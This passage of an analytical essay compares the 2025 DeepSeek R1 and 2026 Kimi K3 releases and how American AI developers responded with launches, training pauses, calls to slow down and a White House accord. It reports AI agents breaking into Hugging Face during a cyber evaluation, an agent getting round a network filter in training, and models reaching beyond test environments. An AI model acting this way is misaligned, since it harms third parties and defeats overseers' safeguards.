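The two shocks differ more clearly in price. R1 cost about 27 times less than o1. Taboga reports that running the whole Artificial Analysis index cost 29% less on K3 than on GPT-5.6 Sol and 57% less than on Fable 5, and that K3 was the slowest of the six models he compared. Moonshot also ran short of computing power and stopped taking new subscriptions within days. Both R1 and K3 gave customers another near-frontier supplier, but R1 also suggested that everyone else was overpaying. Even so, shares in Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell further around K3's release than around R1's, although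 Nvidia's and Microsoft's fell less. By then, American closed models had also lost much of their share of OpenRouter traffic.

Moonshot did not submit K3 for the voluntary American review, according to Mowshowitz. A Chinese company was never likely to give an unreleased model to the National Security Agency. Mowshowitz also found no sign of safeguards against misuse in biology or hacking, and almost no discussion of risk in Moonshot's announcement. American developers were thus being urged to join a review that their Chinese rival did not undergo. Askell and colleagues had described this weakness of national rules.

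### Claude Opus 5, eight days later

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and it went to the top of the index on which K3 had just come third. Google also released new models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash. The sequence resembles January 2025, when OpenAI released o3-mini eleven days after R1. It is open to the same objection, because Axios had already named Opus 5 as a model in development in its article on K3.

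There is good evidence that American laboratories hold back finished models, but the suspicion that they do so to answer rivals remains unproven. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June for safety reasons, giving up much of a lead of several months.

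A rival's release could shorten such a delay, and no one could tell from launch dates alone. The review offers a partial check. If Anthropic gave the government a full 30 days with Opus 5 before 24 July, it handed the model over by 24 June, three weeks before K3 appeared, and K3 had little to do with the date. But the framework was unfinished, and Anthropic could have offered less time or none.

The industry's lobbying after K3 also differed from OpenAI's in 2025, when OpenAI warned against building on DeepSeek's models. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia and a large group of American technology companies, including most of the country's AI laboratories, signed an open letter about the drawbacks of restricting Chinese open models. Taboga lists these as the loss of cheap models, weaker domestic competition and slower adoption.

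### The Hugging Face breach and the training pauses

On 16 July, the same day as the K3 news, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably done it during a cyber evaluation, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR later reported that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack.

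American developers then did something they had not done after R1, and stopped some of their own work:

- In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training for its latest models, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.
- Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.
- In September an OpenAI agent got round a network filter during training. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and it later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported.

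OpenAI said afterwards that the September pause had hurt its competitive position, according to the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai (*两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发*, 2026). The shelved release is stronger evidence than this statement, which a company would be expected to make.

By 19 August the mood had changed enough that *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Siegler noted that the companies had not formally agreed to do so.

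Anthropic's product releases changed less. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days after Opus 5, and new versions of Fable and Mythos 48 days after that. Anthropic thus kept up its release pace while, by its own account, doing more safety work, an increase that a count of its launches alone would have missed.

### Calls to slow down, and the doubts about them

The calls for restraint began before either K3 or the breach. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that governments move too slowly for AI. That month Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. By 14 July, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, had proposed an industry body to test frontier models. Employees of frontier developers published an open letter on 28 July, and by August "pacing the frontier" was a familiar phrase.

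In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that work on the risks could keep up. He had become convinced of this over the previous few months, and his first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly that summer. He also warned that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

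Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported. Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Musk's reply is surprising because he had helped to stop the May draft, and a close Chinese rival had since appeared, which should have made him less willing to slow down. But agreeing with an essay did not commit him to slowing down.

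On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

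Amodei returned to the subject in an essay on 30 November. He disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next flagship model from November to January at the earliest (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of data. The company wanted stronger safeguards first and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay.

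Amodei also proposed federal legislation that would require independent audits and let a regulator block a dangerous release. Hours later, OpenAI proposed adjustable limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence.

Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, eleven days before the essay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders cannot check the pause, because only Anthropic knew the original date and will decide when to resume. Anthropic's October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. The newsletter complains that after the listing, Anthropic presented the same delay to the public as leadership on safety, while every product that would bring in money arrived on time.

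The newsletter concedes that Anthropic probably did move something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk makes the prospectus better evidence than the essay. Anthropic's commercial interest does not settle the matter, because a leading company can sincerely want a slower race and also profit from rules that smaller rivals find harder to meet. Amodei had acknowledged in September that critics accused the company of seeking such rules.

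Others thought Amodei had asked for too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that developers should stop AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal. He quotes Amodei's reason for rejecting a full stop, that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Competition with China therefore still limited how much restraint Amodei would support.

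### Chinese developers keep their pace

No Chinese developer announced a comparable pause. In September Xiaomi released an open-weight model that it said scored above K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to SiliconANGLE. Mowshowitz counts ten releases between R1 and K3, nearly all of them Chinese, that could have caused another alarm like the one over R1.

Whether this makes American restraint futile depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American models. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States. American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies make up about half of that lead through distillation, training their models on the outputs of American ones.

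If American companies held new models back for longer, Chinese companies would have older models to learn from, and the true gap might not shrink. Slowing training itself would reduce the American lead, though in ChinaTalk's judgement it probably wouldn't eliminate it. This weakens the argument, drawn from R1 in 2025, that any American delay helps China.

Lifland doesn't dispute that the United States could stay ahead. But he thinks making very advanced AI safe would take many years of slowdown, and that a lead of months is far too short for that without an agreement.

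### The two episodes compared

| | R1, January 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Close to o1 at about 1/27 of the price | Third on a leading index, at near-frontier prices |
| Government pressure | Falling, as Trump revoked Biden's order the same day | Rising but voluntary, with the review unfinished |
| Safety incidents | None comparable | Hugging Face breach disclosed the same day, and more cases later |
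| Developers' response | Promise of earlier releases, o3-mini on schedule, Deep Research without a system card | Opus 5 in eight days, then training pauses and calls to slow down |

The third row of the table explains developers' caution under pressure better than the government review, which the second and fourth rows suggest as the cause. OpenAI's pauses followed breaches by its own agents. The review was secret, optional and limited to cyber abilities, while Anthropic's November delay also covered alignment, the problem of making a model's aims match its developers' intentions.

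The incidents also influenced policy. After Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed cases of models reaching beyond their test environments, the signatories of the September accord promised that their models would not hack into systems in unintended ways. The incidents therefore confound the effect of policy on developers' caution in late 2026, as R1 may confound the effect of some policy steps in 2025.

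Several other things changed in the same months. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, the models were improving quickly, and the European Commission's power to fine model developers was due to begin in August. Any of these could have made a company more careful.

Theory allows for both responses. K3 made the race look closer, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model the leader takes fewer precautions when the race is closer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back when running ahead of safety looks more dangerous, as it did after the breach.

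Differences between the companies also suggest that the incidents prompted the pauses. All the American developers faced K3 and the same federal policy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which disclosed incidents, each paused or delayed something. Google and xAI do not appear to have announced a comparable safety pause, although K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was higher than those of both companies' models. The comparison covers only five companies, and part of the pattern may instead reflect how hard each developer looked for problems, since one that looks harder will both find more incidents and stop more often.
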